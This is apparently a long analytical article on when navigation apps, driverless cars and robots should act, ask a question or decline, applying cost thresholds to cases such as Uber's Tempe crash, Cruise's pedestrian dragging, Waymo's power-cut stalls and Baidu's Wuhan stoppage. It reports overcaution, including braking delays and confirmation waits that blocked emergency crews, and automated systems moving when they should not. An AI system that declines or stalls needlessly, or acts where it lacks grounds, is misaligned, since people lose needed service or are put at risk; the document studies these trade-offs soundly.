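| Unsuitable or unexplained route preference | 18 | Often | Explain the risk before the driver chooses |
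| Wrong choice between similar place names | 8 | Yes | Ask which place |
| Wrong coordinates for a place | 7 | Rarely | Check another source |
| Missing or wrong objects on the map | 5 | Rarely | Check another source |

The largest group, 64 incidents, involved missing or wrong road attributes in the digital map, such as surface, width, clearance under bridges and who may use the road. In 30 of these incidents, the attribute was a physical characteristic of the road, and in 17 it was the clearance height. The others involved traffic rules, temporary blockages, ferry lines mapped as roads, national borders, private land and limits on bridges. These errors affected lorries more than other vehicles. In one case, a lorry on a road closed to lorries killed a father and daughter in a car.

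If a bridge's clearance is missing from the map, the software can detect the empty field and treat the road as doubtful. But if the map gives 4.5 metres and the true figure is 3.8, the software has no sign of an error and will send a four-metre-high lorry under the bridge with high confidence, whatever the threshold. The study counts missing and wrong attributes together, so it doesn't show how many of the 64 incidents a more cautious system would have avoided.

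A system can still catch a wrong attribute by comparing it with other evidence. The Paxson lawsuit faults Google for failing to notice in its traffic data that nobody had driven across the bridge since 2013. A mapped road that no vehicle ever uses is suspect, at least in a built-up area. But traffic data can also mislead. deCourville recalls that a German artist used 99 phones to make Google Maps show a traffic jam in February 2020.

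Confusion between place names is the easiest cause to deal with. A group of skiers set out for La Plagne, a resort in the Alps, and arrived in Plagne, a town in southern France 715 km away. Driving that distance at 100 km/h takes a little over seven hours. If asking "Which one?" takes ten seconds, the wrong trip takes about 2,600 times as long as the question, so by Chow's rule the device should ask unless the probability that it has the right place is above 99.96%. That probability would rarely be so high for two places with such similar names, and the driver always knows the answer.

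When a route depends on the driver's preference, the navigation assistant also needs to communicate with the driver before the journey, but asking a question isn't enough. The Nevada couple had made their choice without knowing that "shortest" could include a barely maintained road. Lin and colleagues found that drivers in the serious accidents had been given too many options, at least one of which was dangerous. They contrast this with earlier research on everyday driving, in which people wanted more choice of route.

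Unclear instructions are harder to deal with, because the route may be right. Refusing to plan a route through the roundabout would have helped the woman who entered the freeway the wrong way, but withholding directions once she reached it would not. The device would have had to detect in advance that the first left and the first legal left were different roads. Another driver, also at night, came to a freeway on-ramp beside a railway. When his device told him to turn right, he turned onto the track. Ten kilometres later an oncoming train destroyed his car, but he jumped out and survived. Lin and colleagues suggest using public crash records to train a model that estimates how confusing a junction is from the layout of the surrounding roads. They also suggest drawing direction arrows on photographs of the street, which works only if the photographs are recent.

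Another problem may be that satnavs don't show how uncertain a car's position is. A GPS position can be some metres out, so the software moves the car's symbol to the nearest road on the map, a technique called map matching. Lin and colleagues think map matching probably contributed to three incidents in which people drove along a railway track parallel to a road, and to a few in which people drove on the wrong side of a divided road. All of these happened in the evening, when the mistake may be hard to see, and the screen probably showed the car where it should have been.

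Such an error shows up in the position data, because a car on a railway track stays a few metres to one side of the road for kilometres. The paper proposes that the software correct the position less aggressively where two lines run close together, and that after a small but persistent mismatch it ask the driver to look around and confirm that the car is on a road. This would be a form of declining, because the device would stop presenting its guess about the car's position as fact.

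But any question distracts a driver while the car is moving. In five of the 21 fatal incidents that involved distraction, people were using features they didn't need for driving. Lin and colleagues recommend that, in unfamiliar areas, devices switch off extras such as restaurant searches until the car has stopped. The same reasoning applies to questions about the route. A device can ask about the destination and the vehicle before departure at almost no risk. If it becomes unsure about a side road when the car is moving at 100 km/h, keeping the driver on the main road is usually better than asking a question.

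These distinctions allow a rough estimate of how often declining could have helped. If every attribute in the first row of the table was missing, then leaving roads out, explaining risks and asking questions might have helped in 90 of the 120 incidents. If every one was wrong rather than missing, the figure falls to 26. The true number probably lies between these, and even a good warning or question would not have worked every time.

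### Ways to decline a route

A navigation app rarely needs to refuse a whole journey, because it can decline to use a particular road and still get the driver home. Lin and colleagues suggest that map providers should perhaps not add a road to the network until they have good data on its surface and clearance height. The route planner would then leave unverified roads out of its directions.

This would work well where there is another route. But some rural houses stand on roads that no provider has surveyed, and an app that ignored those roads couldn't direct anyone to those houses. It could instead guide the driver to the last verified road and say that it has no data for the rest of the way. A local driver would carry on, and a visitor would know to look before continuing.

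Asking about the vehicle keeps more roads available, since it rules out roads only for drivers who can't use them. A rough country road may be fine for an off-road vehicle but dangerous for an ordinary saloon. A driver could answer once, when setting up the app, and the answer would apply until the vehicle changed. It would not help where the map lacks data on a road's surface or clearance, so the app needs both the driver's answer and the survey data.

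The weather should also affect which roads count as verified, because even an accurate July survey of a firm dirt road is poor evidence of its condition after a storm. Lin and colleagues propose that an app should not send ordinary cars down dirt roads after 20 centimetres of rain in a day, and that it should keep them on main roads, which are ploughed first, after the same depth of snow in freezing conditions. A student from Quebec who followed his GPS onto a logging road was stranded in the snow for three days.

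When the app leaves out a shortcut, it can offer a longer road that is known to be good. For people far from home, Lin and colleagues describe an "easiest" route that favours highways and avoids complicated junctions. This route takes longer to drive, but the app can estimate the extra time fairly well. The drivers in the Mojave might have lost an hour or more in traffic by staying on the main road, but few would have chosen the dirt track if the app had shown both routes and labelled the track as unpaved.

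An app can also withhold part of an answer. If it knows the distance of a mountain trail but not its steepness or condition, it could show the path without giving a time. It can also change the destination. The BBC's *Google Maps updates 'dangerous' Ben Nevis route* reports that Google began sending drivers to a visitor centre after fears that walkers might attempt a potentially fatal route up Ben Nevis, Britain's highest mountain. Google insisted that its walking directions had never led people to dangerous routes, but its driving directions had ended at a car park, from which a dotted line showed the distance to the summit, and a walker could mistake that line for a path. Changing the destination removed that risk without requiring Google to survey the mountain.

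Google Maps already declines to rely on some old information. Drivers can report a crash or an object in the road, and the app asks others to confirm it. If nobody does, the report normally expires. *Google Maps is flooded with incident reports that won't go away* (McNeal, 2026) describes a fault that kept such reports active for hours or even days in October 2026. Expiry suits hazards that soon clear, such as debris on a motorway, but it would be a poor rule for a collapsed bridge, which remains dangerous even if nobody confirms the report.

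On the A9, the app could have declined to act on the closure by keeping the road in its routes, marking the closure as unconfirmed and looking for a second source, such as the road authority. If the closure had been real, some drivers would have made a wasted journey. The app could also have declined to suggest the detour, because a single-track lane is suitable for a few cars an hour, not for main-road traffic.

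The usual precaution is a start-up message reminding the driver to pay attention to the surroundings. Lin and colleagues call such blanket warnings ineffective, citing usability researcher Jakob Nielsen's guidelines on error messages, though they did not test the warnings themselves. The message is the same before a trip to the supermarket and before a drive across a desert, so it gives the driver no information about the road ahead. Someone who has dismissed it on many safe journeys has good reason to dismiss it again. A notice that the next 30 km are unpaved would appear only when it was true, and the driver could respond by turning back.

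### Who should catch the error

Witnesses to these accidents often blame the driver. One wondered why anyone would not question driving into "a puddle that doesn't seem to end". They have a point, because the driver, unlike the software, can see the road. The SNSF article describes a hiking trail in Herisau, Switzerland, where cars and delivery vans keep getting stuck on a steep gravel road closed to vehicles because their drivers follow the GPS and ignore the signs.

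The article reports on a University of St. Gallen study of 90 incidents between 2010 and 2023, again from English-language news. Half of the traffic disruptions were jams, and a third came from heavy vehicles passing through, often on roads not built for them. The researchers want providers to change their routing algorithms and also favour giving drivers more responsibility. Apps would show more information about each route, such as its environmental impact or safety risks, and let people choose. Eve Schade, the study's first author, gives the example of a lorry driver deciding whether to speed through a quiet residential area or spend ten more minutes in a jam.

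Lin and colleagues put the duty on designers. They accept that drivers make mistakes, and argue that researchers should build systems that help people avoid them, especially when the mistakes are fatal. Johannes Schöning, who leads the Swiss project, also co-wrote the 2017 paper, and both teams want drivers to know more about the roads that an app suggests. They differ on how much to leave to drivers once they have that information.

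The accidents give reasons to be cautious about leaving much to the driver's judgment. Paxson was driving at night on a road with no barriers or signs, so a careful driver would have had little to notice. The Nevada couple made their own choice, but without the one fact that mattered, which only the provider could have told them. Once the app has supplied such facts, it is reasonable to hold the driver responsible for ignoring them, as it is for driving past a visible sign.

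Leaving the choice to drivers also works badly when the harm falls on other people. Schade's lorry driver saves ten minutes by going through the residential area, and the residents get the noise and the danger. The St. Gallen team hopes that people will choose to be more considerate, and some will, but the villagers beside the A9 would have had to rely on the goodwill of a whole weekend's drivers. Local measures such as closing a street to through traffic don't solve the problem either. The cars reappear in the next neighbourhood, as the team's Gian-Luca Savino points out, and only the provider can see all the routes at once.

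Road owners also share responsibility. The Paxson family sued the companies it holds responsible for the bridge, and a solid barrier might have saved Paxson whatever the app advised.

The threshold depends on how often drivers catch an error in time. If an uncorrected wrong direction is 100 times as bad as declining, the threshold is 0.99. If drivers catch nine out of ten such errors before any harm is done, a wrong direction is on average about 10 times as bad as declining, and the threshold falls to 0.9. A designer may therefore accept more doubt about a closed street in daylight, where the driver will see the sign and turn round, than about an unlit bridge or the state of a track 50 km ahead. The rate at which drivers catch errors has to come from observation, though. Lin and colleagues cite research suggesting that people in partly automated cars may defer too much to the route they are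 given, and they expect data on road surfaces, rules and weather to become more important as cars drive themselves. If nobody is watching the road, the threshold has to rise again unless the car's own sensors can catch the errors a driver would have caught.

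## What declining costs when the system is already in motion

Chow's rule also requires a figure for the cost of declining, which can change within seconds. A robot parked in a hallway loses almost nothing by waiting for an answer, but a car that stops in the middle of a junction blocks traffic and may be hit by another car. Gaus and colleagues' formula for choosing a threshold assigns the same cost to every declined case. They acknowledge that it leaves out anything that goes wrong during the fallback, such as the collisions caused by driving straight on in their simulation.

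Suppose that a wrong action costs 100 and a correct one costs nothing. The threshold then depends on where the car is when it becomes unsure:

| Where the car is | Cost of declining | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Parked at the kerb | 1 | 0.99 |
| On a quiet side street | 10 | 0.9 |
| In a live traffic lane | 50 | 0.5 |

If the car is 80% sure of its next move, acting has an expected cost of 20 in all three places. It should therefore decline at the kerb and on the side street, but go ahead in the live lane.

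A threshold of 0.5 means that acting and declining are both bad choices, and that the car should have declined earlier. Acting with a 50% chance of being right is still unsafe. Suppose a parked car has a 10% chance of becoming unsure after it joins the traffic, and would then have to stop in the lane at a cost of 50. That risk alone gives pulling out an expected cost of 5. If asking a question at the kerb would settle the doubt at a cost of 1, the car should ask before it moves.

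Of the harms that declining can cause, delay is the easiest to measure. Asking for help also takes up the attention of someone who may need it for something else. A stopped machine can endanger people who never chose to use it, such as a patient waiting for an ambulance. People who lose trust in a system that keeps stopping may also ignore it or switch it off, and then it can't prevent any errors.

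Three cases involving driverless cars show how companies can misjudge these costs. None of the companies published a loss matrix, so we have to infer the costs they assumed from what their software did.

### Tempe, 2018: one second without braking

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

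The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing. It detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

The software then held off braking for one second, a delay Uber called "action suppression". During that second it was supposed to verify the hazard and calculate another path, unless the human operator took control first. Uber told investigators that it had adopted the delay because it was concerned that false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

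When the second ended, the software calculated that the hardest braking it was allowed to use would not prevent the collision. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. The software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at about 39 mph.

In the terms of Chow's rule, the answer was "hazard ahead" and the action was emergency braking. A wrong action would have been a violent, needless stop. Declining meant waiting a second, in which the car travelled about 19 metres at the recorded speeds. Uber gave too little weight to the harm of declining. Suppose a needless emergency stop does 10 units of harm, and waiting a second in front of a real hazard adds 1,000. The car should then brake at once if the chance that the hazard is real exceeds about 1%.

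A rough estimate from the recorded speeds suggests that the car would still have hit the woman if it had started braking when it recognised the emergency, instead of waiting a second. It would have hit her at a little over 20 mph if the software could have braked as sharply as Uber later allowed, but at around 30 mph or more under the braking limit in force at the time. The delay and the limit therefore both raised the speed of the impact.

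After the crash, Uber shortened the delay in stages and then removed it. It also let the car brake hard to soften an unavoidable impact. The company reported no increase in hard braking caused by false alarms, which suggests that it had overestimated how much unnecessary braking removing the delay would cause. However, its top testing speed was now 25 mph instead of 45, so the result doesn't show how many false alarms there would have been at the old speed.

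The delay was only one of several causes. In Uber's simulation, revised software recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. Most of that improvement came from better recognition and prediction, which gave the car a correct answer much earlier. Uber had also set the Volvo's own emergency braking to be off during automated driving.

The NTSB gave the probable cause of the crash as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But Uber's fallback depended on her attention at every moment, and a few months earlier the company had cut the crew from two people to one. The board also found that Uber had not done enough to keep operators from becoming complacent. When a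 person is the fallback, the cost of declining has to include the chance that the person isn't looking.

### San Francisco, 2023: pulling over with a person beneath the car

When a driverless car runs into trouble, its standard response is often to reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition, which may mean stopping where it is or pulling over out of traffic. Pulling over requires the car to move, even when it is meant as a cautious way of declining, and the car can misjudge whether moving is safe.

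On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car steered right and braked hard but still hit her, then stopped. The software then misclassified the impact as a collision with the side of the car and had the car pull over, dragging her forward. A law firm's review, which Cruise later summarised, put the distance at about 20 feet (six metres).

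Here Cruise set the cost of a wrong action too low relative to the cost of staying put. It had designed the software to limit both danger and disruption after a collision, which in many cases meant clearing the lane. Suppose blocking a lane costs 50 and driving on with a person beneath the car costs 100,000. Pulling over is then better only if the chance that someone is under the car is below 1 in 2,000. Just after the car has struck a pedestrian, its software would need very good evidence to estimate the chance that low.

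Cruise estimated that the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. That rate is little help in deciding what the car should do after a collision, because it includes all the miles in which nothing happened. The decision should depend on the chance that a person is under this particular car.

Cruise paused its driverless fleet on 26 October and recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems. It said the updated software would have kept the car stationary. Cruise did not remove the pullover altogether, which is sensible because a car that stays in a live lane after every minor scrape is also dangerous. Whether the car should stay put or pull over depends on how confidently it can identify what it has hit.

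### San Francisco, 2025: waiting for confirmation

On 20 December 2025 a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service there, had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. But a car could also ask a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and it waited for the reply. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" when its service was new.

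The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo (2026) says in a filing to California's utilities regulator that the cars had no notable trouble in the first hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal and replies slowed. Some cars waited at dark junctions for replies, and at about 5:55 p.m. the company suspended its ride service.

829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In more than 96% of these, the car drove on by itself, and in the rest, staff or others had to retrieve it. Waymo notes that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. A summary by the county's transportation authority, SFCTA, refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but SFCTA appears to have counted stops as cars.

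The city's account gives a better idea of the consequences. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), also written on behalf of the police, fire and emergency departments, describes an ambulance that met a disabled Waymo while responding to a call and arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo blocked a fire crew on its way to a working fire. One public transport vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers spent two hours and 36 minutes on 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, including a 53-minute call spent mostly on hold. That day, the public made about 40% more emergency calls than usual.

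The two accounts differ in places. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers had moved its cars, while city records show at least four. Firefighters also had to move a Waymo at the substation where the power cut began, after a call at 2:18 p.m., well before the time Waymo gives for the surge in requests. SFMTA warns that its staff were too busy to record every incident and that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut itself.

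In this case, the penalty for declining was set too low. A short wait for one car at one junction does little harm, and the checks had worked during smaller power cuts. In a large power cut, many cars need help at the same time, and each request makes the others wait longer.

Suppose ten remote workers each answer two requests a minute, so they can handle 20 a minute in total. As long as fewer than 20 arrive each minute, a car waits about 30 seconds. If 25 a minute arrive for half an hour, 150 requests build up, and the next car waits about eight minutes. If blocking a junction costs 1 for every ten seconds and a wrong action costs 100, the cost of declining rises from 3 to 48, and the confidence threshold for acting falls from 0.97 to 0.52. A car that keeps its threshold at 0.97 will keep sending requests and lengthen the queue.

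Even this calculation underestimates the downside of waiting, because it treats each stopped car separately. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) observed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called it an "operational management failure".

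Drivers and pedestrians behave less predictably when the lights are out, so the cost of a wrong action probably rises as well. The cars therefore shouldn't necessarily have driven through dark junctions at 52% confidence. It would be better to have more staff, take the cars off the road sooner or give them information that makes them more certain.

Waymo has done some of this. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert, so staff can respond sooner. The company can also mark a region as having a power cut, which reduces the number of requests. An unlit signal is probably out of order if the whole district has lost power, so this information raises a car's confidence without lowering the threshold.

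In January 2026 Waymo told the regulator that the event raised no safety or reliability issues that new rules needed to address. At a city hearing on 2 March it apologised for the disruption and said it had given its hotline staff more training and introduced a system for handling the most urgent problems first. But according to SFCTA, Waymo would not say how many remote workers it had for each car or how long disabled cars had blocked traffic. Without those figures, nobody outside the company can estimate how much disruption a Waymo causes when it stops to ask.

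### Stopping and failing to stop in 2026

A larger simultaneous stop followed in China on 31 March 2026, when at least 100 of Baidu's driverless taxis stopped in live traffic in Wuhan, some on elevated roads, according to the AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on the company. Police said nobody was injured. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports several rear-end collisions and a passenger stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours. It says the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered a rule to stop where they were.

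FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) notes that Baidu itself had not published the cause when the service partly resumed in August. If the reported cause is right, the rule was sound only if stopping did little harm wherever a car was. That might have been true for a single car on a side street, but not for a fleet on the ring roads. A draft Chinese national standard would require the driving system to find a reasonable response by itself when communications or remote assistance fail. A car could still decline, but it couldn't rely on a remote operator to get it out of the road.

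After robotaxis blocked emergency crews, Texas is bringing in rules that require licences and emergency response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). In a March 2026 letter to the federal road-safety regulator, US senator Markey (2026) reported that companies' standards and qualifications for remote assistance workers varied widely. Those workers largely determine how long a stopped car waits.

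The regulator later called on developers to fix what it described as a clear pattern of interference with emergency workers. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* lists cars that blocked ambulances alongside cars that drove into emergency scenes. If a company made its cars stop less often, they might block fewer ambulances but drive into more emergency scenes.

Waymo's cars made the second kind of error in November 2026, when three of them drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 south of San Francisco. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the state banned the company from its freeways starting 11 November, citing repeated incursions into construction zones. Waymo said nobody was hurt at the Highway 101 site. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the company later recalled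 its software over problems with closed freeway lanes and junctions where people direct traffic.

These reports don't link the incursions to the changes Waymo made after the power cut. But the incursions show why a company shouldn't respond to disruptive stops at dark junctions by lowering the threshold everywhere, including for coned-off lanes where people are working.

### Needless questions, refusals and trust

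For robots that take instructions from people, Derner assigns a penalty of 1 to asking an unnecessary question about a clear instruction, 4 to refusing to carry out a clear instruction, and 20 to carrying out an unsafe one. Derner describes these values as preferences, not measurements, but they show how the threshold depends on whether the robot can decline by asking a question or only by refusing.

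Suppose a robot is unsure only whether an instruction is clear or unsafe. If it can only act or refuse, then on these figures it should act when it is more than 83% sure that the instruction is clear. If it can also ask, at a cost of 1 for a clear instruction and 2 for an unsafe one, the threshold rises to about 95%, because asking about a clear instruction has a lower cost than refusing it.

Derner cites a user study which found that people prefer a robot that tries something to one that refuses. This supports setting a higher penalty for refusing than for asking a question, but it doesn't show how much higher. The preference may also not hold when the attempt could injure someone.

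How disruptive a question is depends on what else the person is doing. At home, a needless question may waste a few seconds. In a moving car, it can take the driver's eyes off the road. In San Francisco, a question from one driverless car could occupy a remote worker while another car was blocking an ambulance. A system that asks often should therefore count how many questions it has asked and how many are still unanswered.

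The cost of lost trust is harder to estimate because it comes later. Suppose each needless stop has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making the owner switch the system off for good, and that the system would otherwise have prevented harm worth 2,000. Each needless stop then has an expected cost of 2 on top of the delay. If the delay costs 1 and a wrong action costs 100, the threshold falls from 0.99 to 0.97. Adding the full 2 is reasonable because, at thresholds this high, nearly all the stops that a small change would remove are needless.

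Wrong actions destroy trust too, so a designer who counts lost trust against declining must also count it against acting wrongly. Cruise said it paused its whole driverless fleet partly to improve trust, after its car dragged the pedestrian. In Wuhan, Baidu's cars had only stopped, yet the service was unavailable for four months.

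## Choosing between acting, asking and refusing

Chow's rule compares acting with a single alternative of known cost. An uncertain robot can usually also ask a person, take another sensor reading or refuse. Refusing ends the task, but after asking or taking a reading, the robot still has to act and may choose the wrong action. The cost of asking therefore includes the errors that remain after the person answers.

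### When a question is worth its price

*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) calculates this cost for a robot arm that has just failed at a task such as picking something up. The robot has a prepared repair for each possible cause, such as squeezing harder if its grip was too weak. The correct repair costs 1. A wrong one adds 10, for a total of 11, because the robot has to undo it and start over. Asking a person what went wrong costs 3. The person names the right cause 80% of the time, gives a useless answer such as "hard to say from here" 15% of the time, and names a wrong cause 5% of the time.

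Let p be the probability that the robot's own diagnosis is right. Acting on that diagnosis has an expected cost of

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 11 = 11 − 10p

If the robot asks, it pays 3 and follows the answer. After a useless answer it falls back on its own diagnosis. The expected cost of asking is therefore

3 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.15 × (11 − 10p) + 0.05 × 11 = 6 − 1.5p

Acting and asking have the same average cost when p, the probability that the robot's diagnosis is right, is 5/8.5, or about 0.59. Below that, the robot should ask. If its diagnoses are right 40% of the time, asking has the lower average cost, at 5.4 compared with 7.0 for acting. At 80%, acting has the lower cost, at 3.0 compared with 4.8 for asking.

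For any other price, the break-even point is (8 − price)/8.5:

| Price of a question | Ask if p is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.59 |
| 6 | 0.24 |
| 10 | Never ask |

The 8 in the formula is the most that asking a question can reduce the robot's expected loss here, before counting the penalty for asking. A robot whose own diagnosis is always wrong has an expected loss of 11 if it acts alone, and 3 plus the penalty for asking if it asks.

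If the person always answered correctly, asking would cost 3 for the question and 1 for the repair. Chow's rule would then give a threshold of (11 − 4)/(11 − 1), or 0.7. Unreliable answers lower the threshold to 0.59, so the robot should ask less often. Even if the question cost nothing, the robot shouldn't ask when p is above 0.94, because the formula assumes that it adopts whatever cause the person names. A robot that weighed the answer against its own evidence could avoid adopting some wrong answers.

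The robot also has to understand the answer. In one of Pathak and Krishna's tests, a model's accuracy after asking fell from 79% to 54% when the replies hinted at the cause instead of naming it. At 54% accuracy, a question that costs 3 is worth asking only if the robot would be right less than 24% of the time without asking.

The penalty for asking a question can change during a task. The robot in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) assigns a high penalty to interrupting someone just after it has asked a question, then lowers it steadily to a minimum. This protects people from a string of questions. It could also discourage an important second question, but only if the designer has set the penalty for an error too low. If a wrong repair added a penalty of 1,000 instead of 10, raising the penalty for a question from 3 to 10 would move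 the break-even point only from 0.94 to 0.93.

The downside of asking also depends on what the robot is doing. Pathak and Krishna note that a robot holding an unstable object may need to reach a safe position before it speaks. The time and risk of getting there are part of that downside.

### Consulting another sensor

A robot can sometimes find the answer without interrupting anyone. Pathak and Krishna add a third option, which is to read another of the robot's sensors at a cost of 0.5. If the robot's diagnosis is right with probability s after the reading, the expected cost is 0.5 + 11 − 10s. Reading the sensor is therefore better than acting at once if it raises the robot's accuracy by more than five percentage points.

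Whether it does depends on the sensor and the kind of failure. In their simulation, an arm dropped objects because its grip was too weak, the object was too heavy or the surface was too slippery. A classifier trained on force measurements from the wrist and gripper identified the cause 98.6% of the time, while the best image classifier managed 54.5%. When the arm failed to find an object, for example because it was hidden or the light was dim, two camera images were enough to identify the cause with 91% accuracy. The contrast is this large partly because the simulator's images don't show grip force, weight or friction. But it shows why a second look may be a poor response to a dropped object, though it is a good response to a missing one.

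The robot's software also has to be able to use the reading. One vision-language model diagnosed 31% of the dropped objects correctly from images alone, and 51% when it also received the force data as text. Its expected costs are as follows:

| Response | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Act on the images | 7.9 |
| Read the force data, then act | 6.4 |
| Ask, if a question costs 3 | 5.5 |
| Ask, if a question costs 6 | 8.5 |

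The robot should ask a person when a question costs 3 and use the sensor when a question costs 6. With the classifier's 98.6% accuracy, reading the sensor would cost only 1.6, and the robot should do that first even if questions were free. Better sensor reading can therefore remove the need for many questions, but it can't help with an ambiguous instruction such as "Put a bolt in tray 1".

### Whether the answer could change the action

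These calculations are examples of what decision theorists call the value of information, an idea that Howard Raiffa, Robert Schlaifer and Ronald Howard developed in the 1960s. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI agents that can ask their users questions. The agent estimates how good its best action would be after each possible answer, averages over the answers, and subtracts the value of its best action now. It asks only if the difference is greater than the penalty for asking.

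However uncertain a robot is, asking a question is useful only if the answer could lead it to a better action. Suppose a robot can't tell which of two mugs its owner had in mind, and the owner would be happy with either. The robot is only 50% confident, so a fixed threshold of 90% would make it ask, but it should just bring one. If one mug has a crack and might spill hot coffee, the robot should ask, even though its confidence is still 50%.

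Dong and colleagues tested the method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping, with several penalties for asking a question. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The alternatives included confidence thresholds that someone had to adjust for each task and penalty. None of the tasks involved a robot, but the result suggests that a system can adapt to the stakes if it estimates them directly.

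Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, tried a similar method in a text simulation of household cooking. A simulated user had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, the system satisfied 56% to 59% of the simulated user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions. It had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, so the test doesn't show whether it would interrupt a task at the right time.

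In a separate question-answering test, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let the simulated user correct a wrong answer afterwards. Their system then asked less often, because a correction supplies the same information as a reply and is needed only when the first attempt fails. A robot can use this approach for actions that are easy to reverse. If it puts a plate on the wrong shelf, the owner can tell it to move the plate, but a correction comes too late once it has poured ordinary milk into an omelette. The owner also has to notice the mistake, which is less likely if the robot works alone.

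Both methods look only one question ahead. They can therefore undervalue a question that becomes useful only with a follow-up, such as asking which room an object is in before asking which shelf.

### Two thresholds for three responses

Refusing makes sense when asking a question would probably be pointless or risky. The computer scientist Yiyu Yao's theory of three-way decisions uses two thresholds. The system accepts above the higher one, rejects below the lower one, and defers in between to gather more information. Both thresholds are derived from how harmful each possible error would be.

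Derner applies this theory to instructions for robots, with accepting, deferring and rejecting becoming executing, asking and refusing. His system, CATWAY, uses the four conditions introduced earlier: an instruction can be clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe. The loss matrix is:

| Response | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
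| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the robot is sure that an instruction is either clear, with probability p, or ambiguous. Executing it has an expected cost of 5 × (1 − p), and asking costs p, because a question is needless only if the instruction was clear. The robot should execute when

5 × (1 − p) < p

which means that p must be above 5/6, or about 0.83. It should never refuse, because asking is cheaper than refusing in both conditions.

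If the alternative is danger, executing costs 20 × (1 − p) and asking costs p + 2 × (1 − p). The robot should execute when

20 × (1 − p) < p + 2 × (1 − p)

This requires p to be above 18/19, the threshold of about 0.95 mentioned earlier. Refusing carries a penalty of 4p, which is lower than the penalty for asking when p is below 0.4. When p is between 0.4 and about 0.95, the robot should ask.

If the alternative is that the instruction is infeasible, the robot should execute when p is above 2/3 and refuse when it is below 1/4. The threshold for executing is lower here because the penalty for attempting something impossible is only 3.

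In practice, the robot may have all four possibilities in mind. Comparing the expected costs of executing and asking then gives this rule:

Execute if P(clear) > 5 × P(ambiguous) + 2 × P(infeasible) + 18 × P(unsafe)

Each weight is the cost of executing minus the cost of asking in that condition. Suppose a robot estimates that an instruction is 90% likely to be clear, 4% ambiguous, 3% infeasible and 3% unsafe. The right-hand side is 0.80, so the robot should execute. If the ambiguous share falls to 2% and the unsafe share rises to 5%, the right-hand side is 1.06 and the robot should ask. The instruction is still 90% likely to be clear, but it is now more likely to be unsafe.

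The rule for refusing is simpler:

Refuse if 4 × P(infeasible) + 5 × P(unsafe) > 3

A robot that is 70% sure an instruction is unsafe should refuse, since 5 × 0.7 is 3.5. At 55% it should ask, if it has no doubt that the instruction is feasible.

### Raising the cost of danger

One might expect a higher penalty for unsafe actions to make a robot refuse more often. In Derner's scheme it makes the robot ask more often instead. The following table shows the thresholds when the instruction is either clear or unsafe:

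| Cost of executing an unsafe instruction | Execute if P(clear) is above | Refuse if P(clear) is below |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.40 |

The lower threshold stays the same because it depends on how asking compares with refusing, and the robot doesn't execute the instruction in either case. To make the robot refuse more often, a designer has to lower the cost of refusing or raise the cost of asking.

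However, this result depends on keeping the cost of asking about an unsafe instruction at 2. Derner shows that this figure includes 1 for the question itself and 1 for the chance that the person insists and the robot gives in. If executing an unsafe instruction costs 20, that chance is 1 in 20. Suppose the operator raises the cost to 100 but the robot still gives in 1 time in 20. Asking should then cost 1 + 100/20, or 6, and the robot should refuse whenever P(clear) is below 2/3, instead of 2/5. A higher penalty for unsafe actions therefore makes the robot ask instead of act only if the robot is also correspondingly better at resisting pressure after it has asked.

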